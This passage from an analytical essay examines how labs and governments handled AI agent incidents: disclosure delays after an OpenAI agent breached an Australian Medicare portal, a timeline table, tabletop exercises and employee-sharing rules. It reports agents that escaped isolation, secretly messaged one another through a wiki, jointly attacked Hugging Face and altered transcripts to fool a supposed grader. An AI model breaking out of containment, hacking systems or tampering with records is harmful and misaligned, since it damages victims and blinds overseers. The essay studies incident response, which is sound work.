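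Even then it sent the message to the agency's inbox for tip-offs from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 am, and staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later, during a daily sweep. After a weekend they started checking whether the weakness was real, and they confirmed it on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI safety institute did not learn of the break-in until nine days after the email. Government staff then worried that OpenAI might announce the break-in before they were ready.

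OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. But Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems might have been affected, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October about new measures to prevent a repeat. Kwon apologised and admitted that the company should have alerted the government sooner. Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business* lists immediate incident reporting among his promises. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) noted that in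 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review, including one to consider compulsory reporting with time limits.

| Case | Who discovered the model's role | From break-in to discovery | From discovery to notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | 9 days | 1 day to Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's first three cases | Anthropic | Up to about three months | 3 days to Irregular and the victims it could reach |
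| Anthropic's fourth case | Anthropic | About seven months | Notified by September |
| British test | AI Security Institute | At most 3 days | 6 days to OpenAI |
| Australian portal | OpenAI | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days to the agency, then 9 more to the prime minister's office |

The delays had different causes, so no single reform would remove them. Anthropic was slow to notice its break-ins but told the victims within days of finding the first three. OpenAI was slow both to notice and to report the Australian break-in, and the Australian government took nine days to tell its own senior officials. Better monitoring would have helped most in Anthropic's case, and a designated phone contact would have helped in Canberra.

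Companies might move faster when an attack is still under way. The Australian break-in was nearly two months old when OpenAI recorded it, so a few more weeks' delay may not have seemed important. But the agency could not fix a weakness it did not know about, and someone else might have found it in the meantime.

OpenAI was also slow to disclose an episode in which its agents used a German programming wiki as a message board. According to Satter, a Reuters reporter, company officials had known for weeks before Reuters broke the story in September. Fortune (2026) reported that the European Commission had received a report about it but would not say when. OpenAI attributed the delay to the lack of a clear industry standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). That is a fair point about an odd episode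 with no obvious victims, except perhaps the wiki's volunteers. It is a weak excuse for the Australian delay, because a company doesn't need an industry standard to tell a website's owner about a break-in.

### The Crowd in the Machine

In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Tomer Simon (2026) compared the wiki episode with the Hugging Face break-in and asked which patterns from human disasters the agents' recorded behaviour resembled. Simon works in Microsoft's security division and used to study how people communicate during disasters. He relied on published investigations and press reports and did not have access to the full transcripts.

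Most of the paper is about the agents, which achieved a crude unity of effort. During the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Nobody had appointed a leader, but one agent came to direct hundreds of others. They developed signals for asking one another to wait or stop, though some agents ignored these and overwrote each other's work. Coordination was much easier for them than for rival companies because most were copies of the same model with similar tasks, and they had little reason to compete.

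The agents also organised much of their work around the mistaken belief that an automated grader would inspect their transcripts to see whether they had solved their tasks legitimately. Some went to great lengths to alter the record. Agreement grew because agents kept confirming the claim to one another, without any new evidence. People in a joint response can also reinforce a mistake this way, as officials did with their low estimate of the Deepwater Horizon leak.

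Simon then argues that the responsible organisations also failed to coordinate. The fullest account of the Hugging Face break-in came from outside investigators who worked at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report. The best evidence is still not public. The public learned of both incidents late. OpenAI later proposed a rule for disclosing such events, but no other organisation had to adopt it.

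Simon's model for a solution is a procedure that Israeli and Jordanian emergency responders developed together for using social media in a shared disaster. The responders also took part in a simulated earthquake with real search-and-rescue teams, in which the team using social media found 95.45 per cent of the simulated casualties and the team using conventional methods found 86.36 per cent. Those figures would fit 21 and 19 casualties out of 22, so the difference may have been only two people. Simon wants labs, cloud providers and regulators to agree on a similar procedure, with a common definition of a reportable incident, rules for preserving evidence and set terms for independent access to it.

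These proposals are sensible, but the paper gives them limited support. Simon argues the point about organisations in a single paragraph and does not measure their delays or compare them with a better-coordinated response. He also helped to write the procedure he recommends. The Israeli–Jordanian case does show that neighbours with a difficult history can agree on practical steps before a disaster. But nobody causes an earthquake, so neither government had to admit fault when it asked for help. Nor could either government win customers from the other's losses. OpenAI had the harder task of telling a foreign government that an OpenAI agent had broken into a public website.

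### What exercises can and can't test

Exercises can simulate a faster crisis than any that companies and governments have faced so far. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held two on AI in 2024, in which officials and company staff essentially played themselves. In June, more than fifty specialists spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through an attack on an AI system. The second exercise, in September at Scale AI's San Francisco offices, dealt with an incident in the financial sector.

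The main product of the exercises was a playbook, which CISA published in January 2025. It explains what companies can voluntarily tell the agency about an AI security incident and what the agency will do with the information. This would save time early in a crisis, but it doesn't show how well the participants worked together. The scenarios also made cooperation relatively easy, because a company attacked by an outsider shares an enemy with the government. A company whose own model has escaped may be less willing to cooperate, for fear that the government will later sue it.

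The Intelligence Rising games deal more directly with rivalry. Players form teams representing governments, including the American and Chinese ones, and leading AI companies. They choose policies and research projects over several simulated years, and facilitators decide the results. Ross Gruetzemacher, who also proposed the AI circuit breakers, reviewed 43 games over four years with three colleagues. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last, and races between teams tended to destabilise the simulated world. Good outcomes usually depended on cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

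This result matches what game theory would predict, but the designers built a race into the game, so the games can't provide independent evidence that real companies are in one. The findings also come from the facilitators' experience of running the sessions rather than a controlled comparison of different rules. Finding that agreements lasted longer when players could inspect one another's laboratories, for example, would have been more informative than knowing only how often players reached agreements.

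The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also put labs and governments into one scenario, *AI 2027*, which it published in April 2025. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants played the AI systems as well as figures such as the American president, the head of the leading lab and the Chinese leadership. The exercises helped the forecasters find plausible sequences of events, but did not test an emergency plan.

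None of these games can show what a company would sacrifice, because a policy researcher playing a chief executive can suspend the company's best product without losing money or being sued. A player may also be braver, more aggressive or better informed than the person who holds the job. Foreign governments are especially hard to play, because Americans acting as Chinese officials may reproduce their own assumptions about China.

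Exercises are much better at finding practical faults. OpenAI or the Australian government could have sent a test message to the Services Australia inbox and timed how long it took to reach the prime minister's office. The test would have cost almost nothing, and its result would not have depended on how well anyone played a role.

### May employees speak to other organisations?

Warnings also depend on whether employees believe they are allowed to give them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, investigate on its premises. The two groups published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report, according to Fortune (2026). Simon notes that OpenAI limited them to thirty word-for-word excerpts from the models' reasoning. Anthropic's later agreement with METR expressly permits Anthropic employees to share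 confidential information with the investigators. It initially runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it.

A dispute at OpenAI showed how much can depend on such permissions. On 9 October the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The Associated Press reported that the researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The three also feared that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

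Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Companies need rules about sharing, since a careless message could expose customers' data or help an attacker. But other employees don't know who was right either, and they still have to decide what to do. If an engineer finds signs at night that a rival's model has been stolen, and isn't sure whether calling that rival could end her career, she will probably wait for a lawyer.

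A company could remove much of that doubt by listing in writing the facts that on-duty staff may share with named contacts at other organizations, and promising not to punish anyone who follows the list in good faith. Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that a lab can grant such permission in writing. But Anthropic granted it for an investigation that began months after the break-ins, and METR does not compete with Anthropic for customers.
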